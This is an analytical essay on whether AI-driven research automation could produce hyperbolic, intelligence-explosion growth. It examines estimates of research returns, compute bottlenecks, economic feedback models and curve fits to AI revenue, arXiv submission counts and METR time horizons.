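By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end speed-up of its own research in an October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the details. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that employees delegated entirely to AI had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

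DeepMind also had an index of Gemini's progress, built from 92 tests. It rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real 30% speed-up would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The result is consistent with both a sharp switch that has not yet happened and the early stage of a smooth handover, when AI's effect is still small compared with the noise.

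Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but that finding does not apply to Google. If Argon's score came from extra computing power, it is not evidence for or against self-improvement.

Google's executives have sounded more confident. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent gains in its models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Kavukcuoglu also said self-improvement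 was speeding up model development.

AI's contribution may have grown since October, because Google has released newer models such as Gemini 4 Neon. Such growth would favour a smooth handover. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect, and he was speaking in an interview about how Google was catching up with its rivals. The October index is better evidence, though it was inconclusive. If DeepMind updated it with the newer models, it could show whether the 30% difference had lasted.

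## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

Even if AI did all AI research, growth might not be hyperbolic. Every improvement in AI software adds to the AI workforce but uses up one of the easier ideas. Growth speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second.

The research equation from the first section, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), contains both effects. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, so that L = CA, it becomes

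dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λ × A^λ/A^β. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1 exactly when r = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, so growth becomes 31% faster. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent. Because β is so close to 1 here, both versions of r come to about 1.39.)

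### What r measures

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether AI algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. "Effort" has to mean all the research done so far, because briefly doubling the pace of research would not double the quality of the algorithms.

The case λ = 1 shows why the threshold is at 1. A^β is then proportional to the total research done, so each doubling of that total yields r doublings of A. If r is one half, each doubling of A takes a fourfold increase in total research. The second fourfold increase takes four times as much work as the first, but the workforce has only doubled, so it takes twice as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and has twice the workforce, so the pace never changes. If r is 2, each doubling takes about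 0.7 times as long as the last. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson's 2023 takeoff report called this last case a software singularity.

### Estimates from past growth

Nobody has yet seen AI do all the research, so researchers estimate r from the years when humans did it. If research labour grew at a steady rate g_L and efficiency at a steady rate g_A, the two effects must have cancelled out, with λg_L = βg_A. Hence

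r = g_A/g_L

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed this ratio and more elaborate methods, including regression and Bayesian inference, in their 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production*. They applied these methods to cases ranging from economy-wide productivity to individual kinds of software. Their central estimates were somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision.

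Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the approach to AI software in a 2025 paper for Forethought, comparing efficiency gains with the growth of research effort. In later simulations, Davidson and Houlden used a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a rapid fizzle and a very fast explosion. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

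*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calculates r from growth rates based on AI companies. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which means it tripled annually, and research labour grew at about 0.85, giving a ratio of r = 1.29. But the efficiency figure is disputed. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates from threefold to sixfold a year, and a sixfold gain would raise r to 2.1.

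According to Li and colleagues, the working paper by Chan's group builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Its central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give r = 1.39. The paper calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, as reported in Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6. Ord follows the usual assumption in economics that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were capped at 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. A λ above 1 might make sense if more efficient software gives a company better AI researchers as well as more of them, but the equation usually represents only the increase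 in their number.

Capping λ and keeping r would be fairer, because a ratio of growth rates measures r but not λ and β separately. The speed of the explosion depends on β as well as r, since ε = β(r − 1). With λ = 1 and r = 1.39, β is 0.72 and ε falls from 0.39 to 0.28, so the explosion still happens, but more slowly.

Records of how much companies use AI don't show whether returns are high enough either. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents ran for 3.1 days for each day of human work in mid-August 2026. Estimating λ or β from this figure would require knowing how much useful research the agents did in that time and how much harder the research was becoming.

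### The 17-month calculation

Chan's group turned its estimate into a timescale. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. With ε = 0.39, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | A compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 |
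| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 64 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 | 256 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 |

After nine doublings, the growth rate is 2^(9 × 0.39), or about 11, times its starting value. Eight doublings would not quite produce a tenfold increase. The paper's headline result comes from this calculation. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that result as progress becoming ten times faster in about a year and a half, if nothing gets in the way. A year of research at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

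The 17.3-month figure is calculated from a smooth curve of progress. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the actual date could be much earlier or later. The result is also sensitive to r. The next table varies only r, with the first doubling kept at 4.5 months and β at 1.01.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 9 months |
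| 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 41 months |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 55 months |
| 0.32 | 1.61 | 44 years |

Outcomes change gradually near the threshold. With r = 0.9 there is no explosion, but AI software still becomes about 500 times as efficient in four and a half years. If λ is capped at 1 and r stays at 1.39, a tenfold speed-up takes twelve doublings and 23 months. Only a much lower r rules out dramatic progress, and the last row of the table comes from the most serious objection to the calculation.

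### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and software progress multiplies the researchers without making more chips. Suppose the input to research is C^κL^(1−κ), where κ is the weight of compute. With C fixed and L = CA, the exponent on A becomes 1 + (1 − κ)λ − β, so an explosion requires

r(1 − κ) > 1

Ho and Whitfill consider a weight of about two thirds, and r would then have to be above 3.

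The historical estimate of r also changes, because if compute mattered in the past, extra chips caused some of the past progress. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, faster than labour. The weighted input therefore grew at 1.15, and dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by this gives r = 0.96 instead of 1.29. When labour grows and chips don't, only a third of this applies, which leaves 0.32. Even if efficiency had grown sixfold a year, the result would be only 0.52. The weight of compute therefore matters more than the dispute over past efficiency gains.

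This objection relies on a weight that nobody has measured well. AI companies have added people and chips at the same time, so their history doesn't show what either would have achieved without the other. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the two effects, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing how software gains change with scale. They also want to know how much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data.

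METR's study of Anthropic gives some evidence on the other side. It found no sign of a bottleneck ahead and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubled pace. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics reply that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because companies also use chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

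The pace of research could double even with a severe bottleneck. If compute has a weight of two thirds and λ is 1, doubling the pace requires labour to become eight times as effective. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported is unreliable evidence, but if it were roughly right, it would fit the pessimistic model as well as the optimistic one. Continued acceleration at a company whose total compute had stopped growing would be stronger evidence against a bottleneck.

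### If returns fall as AI improves

All the estimates of r come from capability levels that AI has already passed through. Li and colleagues note that ε must turn negative near physical limits, at which point r is below 1. But r could start to fall well before that, as researchers run out of good ideas within the current approach.

A gradual fall in ε would remove the blow-up date, but growth could still be very fast. If ε starts at 0.39 and falls steadily to zero over ten doublings, the growth rate peaks at just under four times its starting value and never reaches the tenfold speed-up of the headline result. But A still rises a thousandfold in 22 months, compared with 18 months if ε stays constant.

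Davidson and Houlden simulated how far software progress might go before returns fell too low, with the number of chips fixed. They measure the result in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute about half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. They think returns are probably high enough for at least three years of overall progress in one year before progress slows down again. Ten years of progress in one year would require software limits to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns to stay good until AI gets close to them. They find this plausible but unlikely, and they don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change of paradigm. They say nobody should trust the exact numbers, but the simulation shows why an r above 1 today is not enough to predict a huge explosion.

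### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and eventually to become autonomous in research. But he doesn't expect autonomy to produce a runaway, because each round of improvement would still face diminishing returns. He thinks a runaway would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

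He also argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of the internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes. Benchmark scores implied about four hours for a recent OpenAI model, and the scenario *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours by July. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

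Naam concedes that OpenAI's internal tasks differ from the benchmark tasks. The larger problem is that task lengths don't measure r. They show how far AI is from doing all the research, while r determines what happens after it does. An AI that needs help with a 20-minute task supplies little research labour, even if returns are excellent. If good ideas run out faster than the workforce grows, there won't be an explosion even when AI can work alone for a year. The evidence from OpenAI is a good reason to expect full automation later, but it doesn't support the claim that full automation wouldn't cause an explosion, which depends on the estimates of diminishing returns.

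The shortfall is smaller in other estimates. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of AI progress on research productivity would have to be about 1.7 times as strong (15% per index point instead of 9%). Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 implies a factor of about three. These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, since Cunningham's group studies the loop as it works today, while Ho and Whitfill study one in which AI has replaced all human labour. A loop that still includes human researchers can get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, but in a fully automated loop the shortfall would be permanent unless something other than software improved.

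About six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published its finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. The finding doesn't refute him, because even if r is far below 1, a large increase in research labour speeds up progress for a while before the gain fades as the problems get harder. Distinguishing a temporary gain from sustained acceleration would require holding the degree of automation constant and seeing whether progress kept speeding up.

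### Feedback through chips and the economy

The condition r > 1 applies to software research on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if the software loop is too weak, AI could design better chips and eventually help build more of them. Better chips would run more AI researchers and ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

Davidson and colleagues study this kind of feedback with a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In a simplified version with two technologies, let A be software efficiency and Q the computing power of a chip. If the number of chips is fixed, AI labour is proportional to A × Q. Suppose software doubles 0.6 times for each doubling of research labour, and chip performance doubles 0.5 times. Neither loop could sustain itself alone,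 but together they turn each doubling of labour into 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 further doublings, which is above the threshold of one. This calculation leaves out the compute bottleneck and the time needed to design and manufacture new chips.

Economic growth can create another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more machines, including machines that do research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a condition for explosive growth through this loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Their proof contained an error, which Phil Trammell found and corrected. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a simpler proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Jones gave it the problem.

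In the model, K is the stock of capital, and the population and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Machines do a share α of the tasks in producing goods and a share ω of the tasks in research. (Jones writes β for ω, and 1 − φ for the β used here.) Leaving out constants,

output = A^σK^α

dA/dt = K^ωA^(1−β)

where σ measures how strongly better technology raises output. People invest a constant share of output in new capital, and some of the old capital wears out. Growth is explosive when

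σ/(1 − α) × ω/β > 1

The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. It is larger than σ because the extra capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The second fraction is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1%. Their product is the further percentage improvement in technology that a 1% improvement eventually causes by raising capital. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

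The proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Apart from wear, k then rises at a speed proportional to a^(σ/β), and a rises at a speed proportional to k^(ω/(1−α)). Together, these imply that the speed of a is eventually at least proportional to a power of a, and the exponent is above 1 exactly when the product above is. In that case, a reaches infinity in finite time by the integral test. Wear doesn't change the threshold, because it is only proportional to capital and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

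Unlike the software loop, this one can produce explosive growth without machines doing all the research. If α, ω and β are all one half, growth is explosive for any σ above one half. With σ = 1 and β = 1.01, if machines do half of the work in producing goods, they need to do only slightly more than half of the research for growth to be explosive. But the result depends heavily on β. If ideas in the economy as a whole got harder to find three times as fast (β = 3), then even with research fully automated, growth would be explosive only if machines also did more than two thirds of the work in producing goods.

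These wider loops make eventual acceleration more likely. Forethought thinks that a loop through software and chip design is more likely than not to accelerate, and that one that also includes chip production is very likely to do so eventually. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also finds it plausible that automated research could increase both the number and the efficiency of AI systems and set off a runaway loop. But the 17-month figure doesn't apply to these loops, because it assumes that software alone drives the acceleration and that there are no manufacturing delays.

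## Fits to AI spending, revenue and research papers

Some forecasters fit a growth curve directly to existing data, such as AI sales, AI investment or the number of AI papers, instead of estimating λ and β. If a hyperbola fits the data well, the fit also gives its blow-up date.

### Erdil's calculation from 2021 revenue

Erdil's Metaculus essay used commercial data to estimate k in the equation dx/dt = kf^(1+ε), which models research done by humans. Here x is AI output and f is investment in AI, both as fractions of the world economy. Calculating k requires values for the exponent, the level of investment and the rise in output.

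Erdil took revenue from AI software as the output and put it at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022. Published estimates of AI investment covered different things, and he settled on about $100 billion for 2021. In a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, output therefore rose by 0.0001 in a year when investment was 0.001. For the exponent he used ε = 0.5, which the economist David Roodman had obtained from the long history of world output. This gives

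k = 0.0001/0.001^1.5 ≈ 3

If AGI arrived immediately and the whole world economy went into improving it, x would start at 1 and the blow-up would come after 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. World output would double in the first 70 days.

The exponent that makes this curve hyperbolic came from economic history, not from the AI data. The eight months start only when AGI arrives, and the essay doesn't estimate the time from early commercial AI to transformative AI. Its equation can't give that time without a forecast of investment. If investment stayed at its 2021 level, AI revenue would grow by $10 billion a year and take ten thousand years to match the world economy.

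Erdil doubted that people could spend more than 10% to 20% of world output on AI, because the rush to buy would raise prices. If spending is limited to a tenth of 2022 world output, the interval is 2.1 years. He brought it back down to about eight months by assuming the economy would double two or three times before AGI arrived. His full range of assumptions gave a median of three months, with a quarter of the outcomes under one month and a quarter over a year. But in the middle of that range, the world economy is 90 times its 2022 size when AGI arrives, which would take about 150 years at 3% growth. When he used the earlier arrival dates that Metaculus forecasters expected, the median rose to a year.

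The result also depends on how much of the industry the calculation covers. If the industry consisted of a hundred equal companies, each would have a hundredth of the revenue growth and a hundredth of the investment. Investment raised to the power 1.5 would be a thousandth as large, so fitting the equation to one company would make k ten times as large and shorten the eight months to 24 days. Erdil also had figures for the language model GPT-3, with revenue of about $200 million a year and a total cost of $100 million to $1 billion. If that revenue had built up over a single year, the interval would be 12 days at the higher cost and nine hours at the lower one.

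### What happened to revenue by late 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That equals Erdil's figure for all AI software in 2021. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to FutureSearch.

Such figures could in principle test the exponent. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $72 billion in ten months, a pace of $86 billion a year and almost nine times the growth that Erdil started from. With ε = 0.5, his equation would give this growth if AI investment had risen to 4.2 times its 2021 level, or about $420 billion a year. The required multiple would be 8.6 with ε = 0 and 2.9 with ε = 1. To distinguish these exponents, investment figures would have to be accurate to well within a factor of two and cover the same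 activities in both years. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's own funding at $130 billion, already more than Erdil's total for the industry in 2021. But a company may spend its funding over several years, and this figure leaves out everyone else's spending.

The shape of the revenue curve is easier to check, because in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table combines figures from FutureSearch and Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). Some of the dates are approximate, so the doubling times are too.

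| Period | Anthropic's annualized revenue ($ billion) | Doubling time at that pace (months) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to early March | 9 to 19 | 1.9 |
| Early March to early April | 19 to 30 | 1.7 |
| Early April to end of July | 30 to 65 | 3.4 |
| End of July to end of October | 65 to 81 | 9.5 |

A curve fitted to these figures in April would have shown a slightly shrinking doubling time and implied a blow-up date. By the autumn, revenue was taking more than five times as long to double. Growth recovered somewhat in October, when annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, but the doubling time was still about three times as long as in March. Revenue in Anthropic's accounts grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth had also slowed in dollar terms.

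The research group Epoch AI fitted exponentials instead, in which OpenAI's revenue grows 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. It warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. At 3.4-fold a year, OpenAI's revenue would have risen by 23% between the end of September and the end of November, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it had hardly changed.

A slowdown matters for the economic loop because, as Epoch AI explains, revenue pays for computing power. But revenue is a poor measure of capability because it also depends on prices and competition. The period over which METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic includes both the surge in revenue and most of the slowdown.

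### Pedersen's search for a blow-up date

In February 2026, the blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) tried five series that measure AI progress or the reaction to it:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot
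- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems, posted in the previous 12 months on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals publish them

Pedersen fitted this curve to each series:

y = k/(T − t) + c

Here T is the blow-up date, and k and c adjust the scale and starting level. The curve is a hyperbola with ε = 1, so Pedersen assumed the exponent instead of estimating it. For each possible T, he found the best k and c and recorded how much of the variation the curve explained. When T is very far in the future, the curve is almost a straight line over the period with data. The curve therefore fits a series with no upward bend better and better as T gets later, so the method never gives a date for such a series.

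Four of the five series behaved this way. Only the count of papers on emergence had a best-fitting date, Tuesday 18 July 2034. Without that series, the date moved to the edge of whatever range Pedersen searched. After a reader pointed out three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on it.

Pedersen concluded that human attention was accelerating, not machine capability. The paper count rises when researchers notice and name new behaviour, whereas the more direct measures of machine capability followed straight lines. On this reading, 2034 is when excitement about AI can no longer keep growing at its current pace. He argued that society was already reacting to the expected explosion, for example through companies that cut jobs because of AI's potential rather than its performance. The post is partly a joke and includes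 a countdown, but Pedersen raises a serious question about whether excitement comes before or after progress.

The straight lines are weak evidence that machines are improving at a constant rate. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100%, so neither can follow a hyperbola to infinity. The Copilot series had only two data points. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting the curve, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

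The date for the emergence papers has a different problem, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential. A quantity that doubles every two years has no blow-up date. Yet if it is recorded once a year as it rises from 1 to 8, Pedersen's curve fits it best with T 3.7 years after the last record, and explains more than 99.9% of the variation. A best-fitting date therefore shows that a series bends upward, but not that it is hyperbolic.

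The number of papers on a single topic often grows faster and faster for a few years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers about 81,000 papers from five major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. The total grew by about 30% a year, but some topics stayed marginal for years and then surged. Papers on diffusion models, which are used to generate images, rose from 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023. The simplest hyperbola through those two counts, with c = 0, reaches infinity within three months of the second. The count in 2025 was 2,101, and growth had slowed to 24% a year. The growth of interest in emergence could slow in the same way even if the pace of AI progress didn't change.

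### A fit that put the peak in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. They modelled AI's history as a series of waves, each following an S-shaped logistic curve:

a/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

A wave levels off at a, grows fastest at time m, and lasts longer if w is larger. Jin and colleagues fitted the sum of three such waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The waves grew fastest in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. A single wave fitted to the number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023 grew fastest in late 2024. They concluded that the current wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough started another, and that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

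The data ended in 2023, before the supposed peak, so they contained little direct evidence of a slowdown. The three-wave model fit much better than a single exponential, but it barely beat a model from the study of financial bubbles in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the three-wave model got 168.6 and the bubble model 168.9. The three-wave model had a smaller average percentage error (3% compared with 15%), though this measure gives a lot of weight to the small counts of early decades. Because both models fit about equally well, the data cannot rule out a singularity.

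Later paper counts contradict the forecast. On the S-curve for arXiv, AI papers peak at about 31,500 a year in late 2024 and then decline. Contaldi (2026) counted 6,008 papers listed in arXiv's artificial intelligence category in September 2026, a pace of 72,000 a year. The two counts may define AI papers differently, but submissions in that category grew by about 40% in 2025 and 43% in the first nine months of 2026 instead of falling.

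The category's growth doesn't support a hyperbola either. It grew at a trend rate of 47% a year from 2022 to November 2025 and was about 5% below that trend over the following ten months. An exponential describes its recent growth better than a curve that peaks in 2024 or one with a blow-up date.

### Two breaks in arXiv's growth

Contaldi mainly studied submissions to the whole of arXiv, which have grown by about 9% a year for three decades. He let the growth rate change at unknown dates, searched for the dates that fitted best, and only then compared them with the release dates of AI models. Apart from the disruption of the pandemic, he found one change in 2022–23 and another between December 2025 and February 2026. The exact date of the first depends on how many changes the statistical model allows.

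| Papers | Growth per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Distance from that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the artificial intelligence category | 47% | −5% |
| Listed under computer science | 24% | +6% |
| Not listed under computer science | 8% | +17% |
| Mathematics, not listed under computer science | 7% | +27% |

The 2022–23 acceleration came from more research about AI. The number of papers in other fields kept growing at about its usual rate, so the spread of chatbots had no visible effect there. In early 2026, papers in other fields surged instead, a few months after companies released models that could work on long tasks by themselves, while AI papers stayed close to their trend.

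The later acceleration looks more like a sharp transition than a smooth one. AI models improved throughout 2024 and 2025, but Contaldi found no further change in overall growth in that period. He suggests that output responded only once AI could do multi-step research and writing tasks. If so, gradual progress in AI can have a sudden effect on what people produce with it. But the acceleration occurred outside AI research, so it doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also acknowledges that an unrelated change in mathematics and similar fields could have produced the same pattern, though he knows of none.

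In mathematics, year-over-year growth was about 15% until February 2026, then 32% in May, 46% in June and July, 79% in August and 108% in September. The growth rate was rising, as it does on a hyperbola. It also rises for a while when people adopt a new tool, but that source of growth ends once nearly everyone uses the tool.

### Cheaper papers and new rules

A paper count can stand in for research progress only if each paper represents roughly the same amount of progress. Contaldi's own study illustrates why this is now doubtful. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in less than four hours, and he estimated that the same work would normally take at least a week. At that rate, researchers could produce about ten times as many papers without working longer.

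Some of the additional papers may contain real discoveries. The surge was strongest in fields where people can do research entirely at a desk, which Contaldi takes as a sign that AI now helps to solve problems as well as write up the answers. Single-author papers also rose from 29% of mathematics submissions in September 2025 to 37% a year later. But submission counts don't measure how much new mathematics the papers contained.

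Even without AI assistance, the number of papers can keep accelerating while the supply of new ideas levels off. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers and treated each distinct noun in their summaries as an idea. The field kept growing after 2017 but concentrated on fewer topics. The stock of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after each major breakthrough and later fell below it. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and Lu and colleagues say the data since 2022 are too limited for a firm conclusion about the latest wave.

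In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would limit each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. She called the cap a stopgap, needed because AI had removed the practical limit on how fast people could write. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

Pedersen's curve passes exactly through these three counts and reaches infinity in April 2028. It predicts about 42,300 submissions for October 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152. The error is less than 1%, but this comparison covers only one month, and the curve must fail by April 2028 because arXiv cannot receive infinitely many papers.

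The October record suggests that the cap had little immediate effect. Contaldi had expected this for mathematics, where two thirds of the growth came from more authors rather than from a few people submitting many papers each. At most 23.5% of mathematics papers in September had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have held back no more than that share. But the cap could matter more if AI makes it normal to write several papers a month. Submissions might then level off because of the cap, and a curve fitted to them would show a slowdown even if research had not slowed.

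An earlier arXiv rule may have hidden part of a surge in AI papers. The Decoder reported that in autumn 2025, after receiving many AI-generated review articles and position papers in computer science, arXiv began to require peer review before accepting such papers. The change came shortly before the period in which Contaldi found no surge.

The choice of what to count can create or remove an acceleration. Avasthi (2026) reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over two years, whereas Contaldi's growth rates imply that it doubled. Papers can appear in several categories, which may explain part of the difference. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) initially showed a 73% rise in theoretical particle physics submissions between January 2025 and January 2026. A reader noticed that the search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision. The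 rise was 13% when papers were counted by original submission date.

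## Fits to measured AI capabilities

Revenue and paper counts depend on prices, rules and habits as well as on what AI can do. The best-known direct measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike an exam score, a time horizon has no maximum, so it could in principle grow hyperbolically without limit. Horizons have grown faster since about 2024, and forecasters disagree about whether this acceleration is the start of hyperbolic growth.

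### How METR computes a time horizon

METR proposed the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, d:

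p/(1 − p) = (h/d)^b

The left-hand side is the odds of success. When d equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. These two horizons determine the curve, with b = 0.81. On this curve, GPT-5 succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by 43% each time the task length doubles.

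An AI with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Critics think people read too much into METR's time horizons. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes. These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. If METR's human times were all double the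 true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grows with task length would also distort the doubling time, and METR has to estimate task lengths most often for the longest tasks.

### The hyperbola that fitted better by mistake

Later in 2025, a forum user called Valentin2026 fitted this curve to METR's horizons, including the one for GPT-5:

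H = C/(T − t)^q

H is the horizon, t the date and T the blow-up date. This is the hyperbola from the first section, with ε = 1/q. He chose q in advance and fitted T to the data.

| q | ε | Blow-up date | Time from month-long tasks to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
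| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The fit kept improving until q reached 40, but Valentin2026 thought even q = 3 was a stretch. He assumed that an AI able to do month-long tasks would be within a few months of doing tasks of any length. The last column shows that larger values of q are inconsistent with this assumption. Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, so he moved towards expecting powerful AI sooner.

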